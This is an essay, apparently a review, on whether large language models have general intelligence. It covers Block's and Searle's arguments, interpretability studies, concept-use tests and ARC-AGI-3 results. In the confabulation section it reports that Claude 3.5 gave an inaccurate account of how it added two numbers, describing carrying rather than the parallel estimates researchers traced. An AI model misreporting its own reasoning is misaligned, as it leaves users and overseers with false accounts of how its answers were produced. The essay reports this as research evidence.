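Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, thought this argument far too quick. On a plausible view, general intelligence includes forming new goals in response to new situations and pursuing them flexibly, and someone who holds that view will deny that the oracle is generally intelligent. The best response is to separate intermediate goals from ultimate ones. An agent asked to repair a program will form intermediate goals that nobody listed, such as reproducing the fault and then examining a particular file. It did not choose the ultimate goal of repairing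 the program, but employees often work on goals that someone else has chosen. If Conner requires flexible intermediate goals, agents can meet that requirement to some degree, and experiments can measure how well. If he requires ultimate goals of one's own, it is hard to see why lacking them would make a person less intelligent rather than less independent.

Chen and colleagues argued that intelligence does not require a body, since people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated well by radio. They also cited the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated largely through text and synthesised speech, but he is a weak example because he had a body and a lifetime of experience in it. Daniel Story noticed a more serious problem, which is that Chen and colleagues' own definition of general intelligence refers to humans. They defined it as the ability to do almost all the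 cognitive tasks that a human can do, and some of those tasks involve controlling movement, so they cannot dismiss a demand for motor skills as bias towards humans.

The word "almost" allows for exceptions, and most people would not think someone less intelligent for being paralysed. Conner offered a better reason to care about bodies, which is that they supply feedback from the world. A chatbot answering a single question gets no such feedback, but an agent does, though mainly from files and websites. An agent may therefore have what Conner thinks matters about a body without having limbs.

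Critics also point out that children learn from far less language than LLMs do. Chen and colleagues replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who reached it in a year. The two are equally skilled at chess, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, so the example persuades only those who already equate intelligence with the resulting skill.

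### Block's look-up table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, still gives the clearest reason to doubt that intelligent behaviour is sufficient for intelligence. Block considers every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because English has a limited number of words and people type at a limited speed. He then supposes that a large team of programmers lists all the conversations in which the second speaker always responds sensibly. To keep the responses consistent, they might write down what his Aunt Bertha would say.

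A simple machine stores the list. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. When the interrogator answers, the machine picks one of the conversations that begin with those three lines and types its fourth, and so on. For an hour, it will respond sensibly to anything anyone types, yet Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The only intelligence it shows is that of the programmers, who thought of every reply in advance.

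Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, though he did not think the process must be human-like. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as people do but processed information differently. His argument excludes only certain processes, such as looking up answers that someone else has worked out.

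The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimated that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible sequences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied, correctly, that this does not matter for a definition of intelligence, because a definition fails if a counterexample is even conceivable.

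But Chen and colleagues were offering evidence, so what is physically possible matters a great deal. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed the Turing test, has 405 billion weights. By Block's estimate, there are about 2,500 meaningful 20-word sentences for each weight, so the model could not store a separate reply even to each possible opening line. To respond sensibly to most of them, it has to compress, using regularities that hold across many sentences, and generalise to sentences that were not in its training text. Block allowed that a machine with general principles of learning and problem-solving would have an intelligence of its own, even if people had built those principles in.

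The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who raised the look-up table against Chen and colleagues at Daily Nous, said that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs need not be bigger than the universe. His argument assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which the look-up table cannot establish because LLMs do not work the way it does.

Still, compression does not guarantee understanding. Block also imagined a smaller machine that combined some stored conversations with ELIZA-style tricks, and suggested that it might do as well as ordinary people, who get bored and ramble. An LLM might similarly get through a casual chat with memorised phrases and superficial cues. The full table is too large for a model to look everything up, but a model could still look up a good deal and improvise badly elsewhere. To find out whether it does, researchers have to give it problems whose answers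 nobody has written down, or examine what happens inside it.

Some defenders of behavioural tests would also require the system to avoid a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block answered that adding this requirement concedes his point, because it concerns the system's internal process. He was right, but Chen and colleagues could concede this and keep their conclusion.

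### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued against the idea that running the right program could by itself produce understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching characters by shape and for handing certain characters back. Without telling him, they call the batches a script (background knowledge about, say, restaurants), a story, and questions about the story. They call the characters he hands back "answers".

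Eventually the rules become so good, and Searle so practised at following them, that his answers match a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so it would not understand either. In Searle's terms, a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their form) but no semantics (a grasp of what the symbols are about).

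The Chinese room argument applies to LLMs as much as to the hand-written programs of 1980, because a person could in principle do a network's arithmetic with pencil and paper. Unlike Block's machine, the room can contain any program, including one that compresses and generalises, so pointing out that LLMs are too small to be look-up tables does not answer the argument.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. The person in the room does not understand Chinese, but perhaps the whole system does, including the rules and the notes. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese, so no system inside him could understand it either. This conclusion does not follow, because a process carried out in Searle's memory might have an ability that Searle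 himself lacks, just as a person's heart is a pump although the person is not. Searle also complained that the reply's defenders assume without argument that the system understands. The reply does not show that the system understands, but it is enough to defeat his proof that the system cannot.

His example also relies on an intuition about a person shuffling paper, which is harder to trust at the scale of an LLM. To produce one token, LLaMa-3.1-405B performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its weights. At one operation a second, a person would need more than 25,000 years per token, so it is hard to know what to expect of the process by imagining someone working in a room for an afternoon.

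Searle considered some stronger cases. If engineers connected the room to a robot's camera and motors, he would receive and return more symbols without knowing what they did. If the program simulated every neuron of a Chinese speaker, he could replace the neurons with water pipes and open the valves himself. He thought that neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, brains produce understanding through their physical causal powers, which a simulation leaves out. He allowed that other materials might have the same powers and called this an empirical question. But he did not identify the powers or explain how to test for them, so we cannot use his argument to find out which machines have them.

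Searle also agreed that it would be rational to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved like a person, as long as nobody knew how it worked. He would withdraw the attribution if he learned that a program controlled the robot, and no improvement in its behaviour could then change his view. Accepting his whole argument therefore has no bearing on whether an AI system is human-level.

### Does knowing the mechanism count against a machine?

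Chen and colleagues consider it a bias to require more of machines than of people. Maudlin disagrees, and compares the problem to judging whether an apple is real. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple was grown, but if the shopper learns that many people are making convincing imitations, it is not prejudice to look harder. We infer that other people are intelligent because they presumably produce their behaviour much as we produce ours. An LLM did not grow up or go to school, and engineers trained it on what people wrote. Maudlin thinks any inference to the best explanation has to take this evidence into account.

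He is right, and this weakens the comparison with other people. A system trained to reproduce human text would tend to sound intelligent whether or not it was, so a fluent conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence from an LLM than from a stranger or from Chen and colleagues' alien on the radio. But the same reasoning can also support the case for a machine's intelligence. Copying cannot explain a correct solution to a problem that nobody had solved. Finding that a model solved problems by a sound general method would also strengthen the case. Maudlin's standard, that the process must be appropriately similar to the human one, is hard to apply because, as he says, nobody knows how the human process works.

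Alfredo Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, arguing that people and LLMs are not comparable black boxes. He says that human intelligence is the natural phenomenon from which we get the concept of intelligence, and that we have no explanation of human thinking other than intelligence. In his view, the statistical optimisation of token prediction is already enough to explain an LLM's behaviour, without reference to understanding. To establish that a machine had general intelligence, he argues, someone would have to show that its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

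No machine could meet that requirement, however intelligent, because everything a machine does results from its mechanism. People would fail too if neuroscientists fully explained how neurons produce a line of reasoning, and nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci also makes the mistake Lin described, of treating the training objective as a full account of the finished system. Leon Bergen told Johnson that developers have built highly capable systems and "do not understand why we were successful". Turing foresaw such a case. He wanted his game to admit machines whose makers had built them largely by experiment and so could not satisfactorily describe how they worked.

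In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that it is circular to define general intelligence as the ability to do cognitive tasks if cognitive tasks are those that require intelligence. He also considers this definition so broad that a mere simulation of intelligence would satisfy it, much as pyrite would count as gold if "gold" meant any yellow metal. Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

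Feser then compares AI to stage magic. Penn and Teller are not performing real magic, however impressive the illusion, because their methods are only designed to look like it. He thinks AI is likewise designed to simulate intelligence. It responds to the physical form of symbols rather than to their meanings, so in his view improving the program only makes the illusion more convincing.

Feser is right that Chen and colleagues needed a better definition. But the analogy with magic fails where the product of intelligence is valuable in itself. A magician who appears to saw someone in half hasn't done so, but a program that "simulates" adding two numbers produces a real sum, and a valid proof is valid whoever or whatever wrote it. Developers also aim at more than resemblance when they reward models for correct answers. Feser can still insist that a machine grasps no meaning, but he relies on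 Searle's distinction between syntax and semantics, so his argument faces the same difficulties as Searle's.

### What AI proofs add to the evidence

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an early 2026 reply to Chen and colleagues, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argued that statistical approximation is not general intelligence. They gave the example of pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, including ones they had not seen before. This success does not imply that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else. Similarly, an LLM may agree with people about which news sources are reliable but use different criteria, and may remain confident where people withhold judgment for lack of evidence.

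The "approximation" objection is largely empirical, though it sounds conceptual, like Searle's. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus found AI systems unable to perform reliably in unfamiliar situations, reason over long stretches, or pursue goals without constant human help. These abilities can all be observed in behaviour, so new results can count for or against the objection.

LLMs had solved some of the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus gave these results little weight. They argued that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and that the models seemed mainly to search and recombine existing techniques quickly.

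The first of those reasons no longer holds for AI mathematics in general. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years, according to *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

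The proof also answers one version of the objection about look-up tables. Block's machine can only repeat what its programmers have already thought of, and nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to store. The proof is also consistent across 17 million lines, which makes it hard to maintain that AI systems cannot sustain long chains of reasoning.

Recombination is harder to judge. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This may well be recombination, but human mathematicians also combine ideas. Turing responded similarly to the objection that machines never do anything really new, asking who could be certain that their own original work had not grown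 from what they were taught. If recombination can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, it is no longer a reason to rank models below mathematicians.

The objection about human help is stronger. Alpöge chose the problem and steered the work, so the proof is evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together, and Claude's share of the credit is uncertain. With that qualification, the proof puts models at a superhuman level in mathematics, a level Chen and colleagues did not claim for them in February. It does not show the breadth they did claim. Computers can check answers in mathematics, which is unusual, and a model that proves theorems might still misjudge a news source.

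The proof also does not show that Claude understands the Riemann hypothesis as a mathematician would. Mathematicians usually show that they understand a proof by explaining why it works. Although Claude's result is better than human-level, its presentation is not at all human-like. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

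Proving a theorem would not persuade Searle, Vannacci or Feser that an AI is intelligent. Searle's room could produce a proof as easily as a story, Vannacci would attribute the proof to token prediction, and Feser would call it an excellent simulation. One reader of Feser's essay asked whether any behaviour requires intelligence and will therefore always be beyond computers. Another replied that Feser's point does not depend on how good the simulation becomes. Yet Feser also writes that tripping up a program reveals its lack of understanding. If success is not evidence of understanding because a simulation could produce it, it is unclear why failure should be evidence against understanding, since people who understand what they are saying also make mistakes.

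## What do models' inner workings and errors say about understanding?

A model can help prove a theorem, but the proof does not settle whether the model understands the theorem. Researchers can also look for evidence of understanding in a network's internal activity, which the field of interpretability studies, and in its mistakes, which sometimes reveal how it reaches correct answers too.

### What would count as understanding

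Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. Someone with this grasp can use a concept consistently. A person who understands what a haiku is can define, recognise and write one, and can repair one that has lost a line. Understanding also lets people answer counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen if things were different. An astronomer can work out how the Earth's year would change if the Sun were twice as heavy, although nobody has observed this.

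To show understanding, a model also has to reach the right answers for the right reasons. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes one that didn't in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. A network from a 2018 paper was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs, but it relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions. In a clinic that put a ruler in every photograph, it would probably have labeled many benign lesions malignant.

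A system can pass these tests in one subject and fail them in another.

### Concepts, facts and rules inside networks

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three grades of understanding and look for each inside networks. The lowest, conceptual understanding, is recognising the same thing under many descriptions. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It appeared when the text named or described the bridge, in several languages, and when the input was a photograph of it. It reached full strength only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore influences what the model writes and is not just a by-product of processing.

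The next grade is understanding the state of the world, which means connecting concepts into facts and updating them as things change. The classic example is the network trained on Othello moves. Researchers could read the board from its internal activity and change its predictions by editing the board represented there. It would be hard to get this result from a network that didn't track the board, because one move can flip discs in several directions and a list of past moves does not directly give the colour of any square. Li and colleagues also withheld from training every game that begins with one particular move, a quarter of all possible games, and the network still predicted legal moves in them.

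The highest grade is principled understanding, in which a general rule replaces separate facts. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition "modulo 113", which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

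Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network was doing. It turned each number into an angle on a circle and combined the angles with the trigonometric formulas for adding them. For two numbers *a* and *b*, it scored every possible answer *c* roughly like this:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over five values of k

Each *k* is the speed of a separate dial. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, and wrapping past 113 needs no extra step because a full turn returns the dial to its start. A single slow dial barely separates neighbouring answers. With *k* = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, while the right answer, 13, scores 1. On a dial 40 times as fast, 14 would score −0.61, but some distant wrong answers would score almost 1. Adding the scores from several dials gives the right answer the highest total, because only the right answer scores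 high on all of them.

The network seems to do more than superficially imitate sums, since it learned a method that works for every pair of numbers without being given a definition of addition. But it learned one narrow task, and the researchers got this result only when they penalised large weights during training, which pushes a network towards simple solutions. An LLM learns thousands of tasks at once and has room to memorise a great deal.

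### Several methods at once

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how a much larger model, Claude 3.5, adds 36 and 59. Some of its internal pathways estimate the answer at about 92, while others compute that the last digit is 5. Together, these results give 95. A person adding on paper also finds the last digit from 6 + 9, but then carries the one and doesn't need an estimate.

Beckmann and Queloz consider this mixture typical. When the same model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, words such as "plays" trigger a pathway that makes every sport a more likely answer, while another pathway links Jordan to basketball. Even the Othello network combines its record of the board with cruder rules, such as favouring edge squares late in the game, when moves there are more common. Nanda and colleagues found that the network seemed to rely less on its record of the board in the last few moves.

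A language model may have a sound method for a task and still use a worse one. Studies of how models handle logical arguments found circuits that process the form of an argument correctly. But the models were less likely to accept a valid argument when its content was absurd, such as a claim that apples are institutions, because other pathways respond to the plausibility of the statements. We therefore can't infer from a mistake that a model has no good method, or from a correct answer that it used its best one.

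In 2025, Merullo and colleagues separated some of these methods by removing weights that matter for only a few inputs. The models got worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage they were given. The same network therefore contains both memorisation and more general processing, so it is incomplete to say either that LLMs "just memorise" or that they understand whatever they can talk about.

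### Defining a concept and misusing it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can use the concepts they explain. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it agreed that the word did not rhyme. The paper calls such cases "potemkins", after the sham villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

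Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, dominant strategies and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When they had to say whether something was an example of the concept, their error score was 0.55, where 1 is as bad as guessing. Since guessing gets half of such questions wrong, they misjudged a little over a quarter.

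A second experiment tested whether each model's answers were consistent with each other. Each model generated an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it as one or the other in a separate conversation. On a similar scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, which is closer to guessing than to perfect consistency. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did far better, scoring 0.03 and 0.04.

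That improvement did not carry over to using concepts correctly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, was only slightly better than V3 at recognising examples, no better at producing them and worse at editing them. A model can thus be consistent and still wrong, which is closer to how people misunderstand things. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

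All the models came out between the spring of 2024 and early 2025, so the figures cannot serve as error rates for the much more capable models of late 2026. The figures do show that a good definition is weaker evidence of understanding from an LLM than from a person. An LLM has read many definitions of a slant rhyme, whereas a person who can define one has usually also heard some.

A more serious gap in the study is that it did not give people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues argued that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they supported this with examples. The argument is convincing for rhyme. It is less convincing for another of the models' tasks, deciding whether a stranger's Reddit post displays a particular psychological bias, because plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss a case of it.

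### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts planets' movements also learns why they move. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses and could predict them very well. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force that depends on the two bodies' masses and the distance between them (F = Gm₁m₂/r²). The same law applies to falling apples and tides.

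The researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, although a few examples should have been enough if it already represented something like Newton's law. When a program searched for the formula that best described these predictions, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. A simple comparison program given the true positions, speeds and masses recovered Newton's law every time.

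Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three LLMs from the first half of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the force at the others. The results were mostly poor, although all three models could surely have recited the law of gravity. But the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force, so the models had to recognise the law as well as apply it, and a physics student might also have failed to recognise it.

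A later paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), attributes the first network's failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded the coordinates. They had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. It never fully learned how the positions were arranged in space, and without accurate distances it could not represent a force that depends on distance.

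Liu and colleagues trained networks on numerical coordinates instead, adding noise to make the networks robust. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. A network given 100 encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A network given only two encoded the force at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and velocity, and the force then determines where it goes next.

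So training on prediction can produce a network that represents force, which weakens any general conclusion from the first study. But the researchers had to restrict the network, and they chose the restriction because they already knew Newton's law. The network with the longer view, which used Kepler's method, predicted more accurately, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have kept it. The test was also easier than the one Vafa and colleagues set, because force only had to be found in the network's activity, while their test required the network to use force in a new task.

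The case also suggests that "does it understand?" is too coarse a question. Kepler understood something about orbits without having the law of gravity. He could say where Mars would be next year, but not how its orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained networks further to draw the whole board, the boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks had kept the information about the board that their task required.

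### Agreement with people by other routes

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, the sceptics Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue more broadly that LLMs have learned how language behaves and do not represent the world at all. They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of words, in which each step depends on learned probabilities, and say that larger models only make the walk more fluent.

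This account, like others that treat LLMs as mere text predictors, leaves out how the system arrives at its probabilities. In the Othello network, they depend on a record of the board. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) explains why something similar might happen with ordinary text. A vocabulary contains thousands of distinctions that earlier generations found useful, such as words for exact numbers, without which people struggle to keep track of exact quantities. The paper argues that a powerful enough learner that has to predict language well will reconstruct much of the world the language describes. Evidence from inside networks supports this view for some subjects, but it does not show how much of the world a given model has reconstructed.

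Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger case that models can agree with people for different reasons. In a study published in *PNAS* in 2025, Loru and colleagues had language models and people rate the reliability of news sources. The ratings were similar, but the criteria behind them differed, and the models seemed to give more weight to associations between words. This difference matters most in unusual cases. A model that gives low ratings to sensational wording will agree with a careful reader about most bad newspapers but will rate a fabricated story as reliable if its tone is sober. The comparison is limited, however, because the criteria that people and models give for a judgment are not always the ones that produced it.

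### Jagged results

Models' mixed methods help explain why their abilities are uneven. Mitchell illustrates this unevenness with a word problem from a study by Apple researchers. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly undersized. How many kiwis does he pick in all?

The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the five small kiwis still count. A typical wrong answer is 185, which comes from subtracting them. Nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the answer, and "but five of them" usually introduces something to subtract, so a model that relies on such cues will do well until a problem includes an irrelevant detail. Every model tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details than on the originals. Scores on the original problems therefore overstated how well the models understood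 what they were counting.

A model may also score high because it has already seen the questions. Mitchell notes that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

The Apple researchers tested models from 2024. A correct answer to the kiwi problem from a current model would prove little, because the problem has been public since October 2024. A fair retest would need new problems with new distractions. There are better reasons to think that unevenness persists in some form. In late 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped create these systems, said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". A more recent sign is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was sound but had an unreadable write-up.

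### People make mistakes too

Defenders of AI reply that people also take shortcuts, memorise and invent explanations, yet nobody denies that people understand things. There is good evidence for this reply. Psychologists have known for decades that people are less willing to accept a valid argument when its conclusion is unbelievable, so the models' trouble with absurd arguments is one that people share. Memorising is also compatible with understanding, since someone can know the times tables by heart and still explain what multiplication is.

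People also give false accounts of their own thinking, which psychologists call confabulation. In the 1970s Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality, and none mentioned its position. Claude 3.5 did something comparable when asked how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, as a textbook would, but researchers had traced it making parallel estimates instead.

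This shows that a single silly mistake doesn't prove a complete lack of understanding, but it doesn't answer the argument based on the pattern of mistakes. A person who can do research-level mathematics will rarely be misled by an irrelevant detail about small kiwis, and people rarely explain a rhyme scheme perfectly and then write a line that fails to rhyme. Beckmann and Queloz add that people can notice when a shortcut is failing and look for a principle that covers all the cases, while an LLM's mechanisms seem to run side by side with little coordination. That was a fair description of the models they discussed, but reasoning models are much more self-consistent, which suggests that the difference is one of degree and that training can reduce it.

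Researchers need to give people and models the same altered problems to find out how much their patterns of errors differ. Otherwise, they can easily end up measuring models against an ideal person who never misapplies a definition.

### Different, or absent?

Another reply is that models' errors are unlike ours, but that this difference does not count against their intelligence. Mitchell herself, a prominent critic of claims about AI, calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She recommends testing it with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, which cannot explain themselves and may succeed in unexpected ways.

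She also mentions Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse was watching for tiny movements that people made when he reached the right number. Hans could not add, but he could read human posture better than the people present. The reply is therefore half right. An unfamiliar process may be a real ability, but it may not be the one the test was supposed to measure, and it will fail in different situations. The modular addition network's process is unfamiliar but really is addition, since it works for every pair of numbers, whereas looking for rulers is not a way of recognising cancer.

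In 2024, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argued against drawing conclusions about people from AI systems' human-like results. They called these systems "decoys", or misleading models of human thought, and argued that psychologists who treat them as minds like ours will end up with a distorted picture of people. They also offered a mathematical proof that no feasible procedure can learn human-like thinking from data about human behaviour. The proof is the weaker part of their case, because it covers arbitrary patterns of behaviour, and critics have replied that human behaviour may be regular enough to be much easier to learn.

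Their warning does not depend on the proof. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud, but add that some attributions of mental abilities to machines may be correct. The traced examples show how the impression can mislead. Claude gets 95, as schoolchildren do, and its account of its addition describes their method, but it actually estimates the total and works out the last digit in parallel. A psychologist would be wrong to believe that account, or to use Claude's actual method as a model of how schoolchildren add.

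## Can AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks as people do?

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test how well a system learns tasks that its training has not prepared it for. ARC Prize, the foundation he set up with Mike Knoop, has since produced two harder versions. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games that the foundation gives to people and AI models without explaining the rules.

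### Why the puzzles became games

In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second. The foundation kept the puzzles for official scoring private so that models could not memorise them.

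The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains why keeping test puzzles private no longer ensures that they are unfamiliar to a model. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions that a program has verified. The private puzzles will then resemble ones the model has practised. The foundation believes this happened with the leading models, intentionally or not. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's exact number-to-colour code, although the prompt neither gave the code nor mentioned ARC.

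The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Reflexes don't matter, because the grid changes only when the player acts. As in the earlier puzzles, a player needs only basic knowledge, so the designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught, and the designers made sure random play would almost never win them.

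The player therefore has to explore, learn how the game works, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. Of the games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly work in different ways, so practice on the public games should help less. The model scores below come from 55 of the private games, except where stated.

### What counts as human performance

To find out how people learn the games, the foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. They had no instructions and only one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each candidate, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them had solved from beginning to end.

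The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but people often fail to finish them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another. The private games are harder, so a typical person would probably leave many of them unfinished.

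The score for each level depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *h* is the human baseline for the level and *a* is the model's number of actions. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. A model that needs 20 actions scores 25%. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for trial and error. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can do any amount of reasoning between them without lowering its score. To save money, the official runs stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions. The model that needs 100 actions would therefore be stopped after 50 and score zero, a negligible difference from 1%.

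A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with later levels counting for more, and the total score is the average over all the games. A model that solved every game could therefore total only about 60% if it used about 30% more actions than people needed, since (1/1.3)² is about 0.59.

ARC Prize originally set the baseline for each level at the number of actions taken by the second-best person. It found that this rewarded luck, because in at least one level an early choice made without the necessary information could rule out the shortest route. It switched to the median among people who completed the level. Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 18 and 25 actions. A model that takes 14 would have scored (10/14)², or 51%, under the old rule, but scores 100% under the new one. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a single level from 100% to 115%, so that very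 efficient play on one level can make up for slightly inefficient play on another.

These changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point at the time. The new rules were in place by April 2026, so they cannot explain the much larger gains that came later. But a perfect score now requires matching a typical person among those who succeeded, rather than nearly the best of about ten people.

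### From under 1% to 100%

At the release in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%. The foundation examined 160 of their runs and traced the failures to three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% on July 9 and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% on July 24. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's reasoning between steps. By mid-November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models that scored above 97%.

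Astra also needed fewer moves than people to learn the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the harness that preserves its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once the leading models figure out how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

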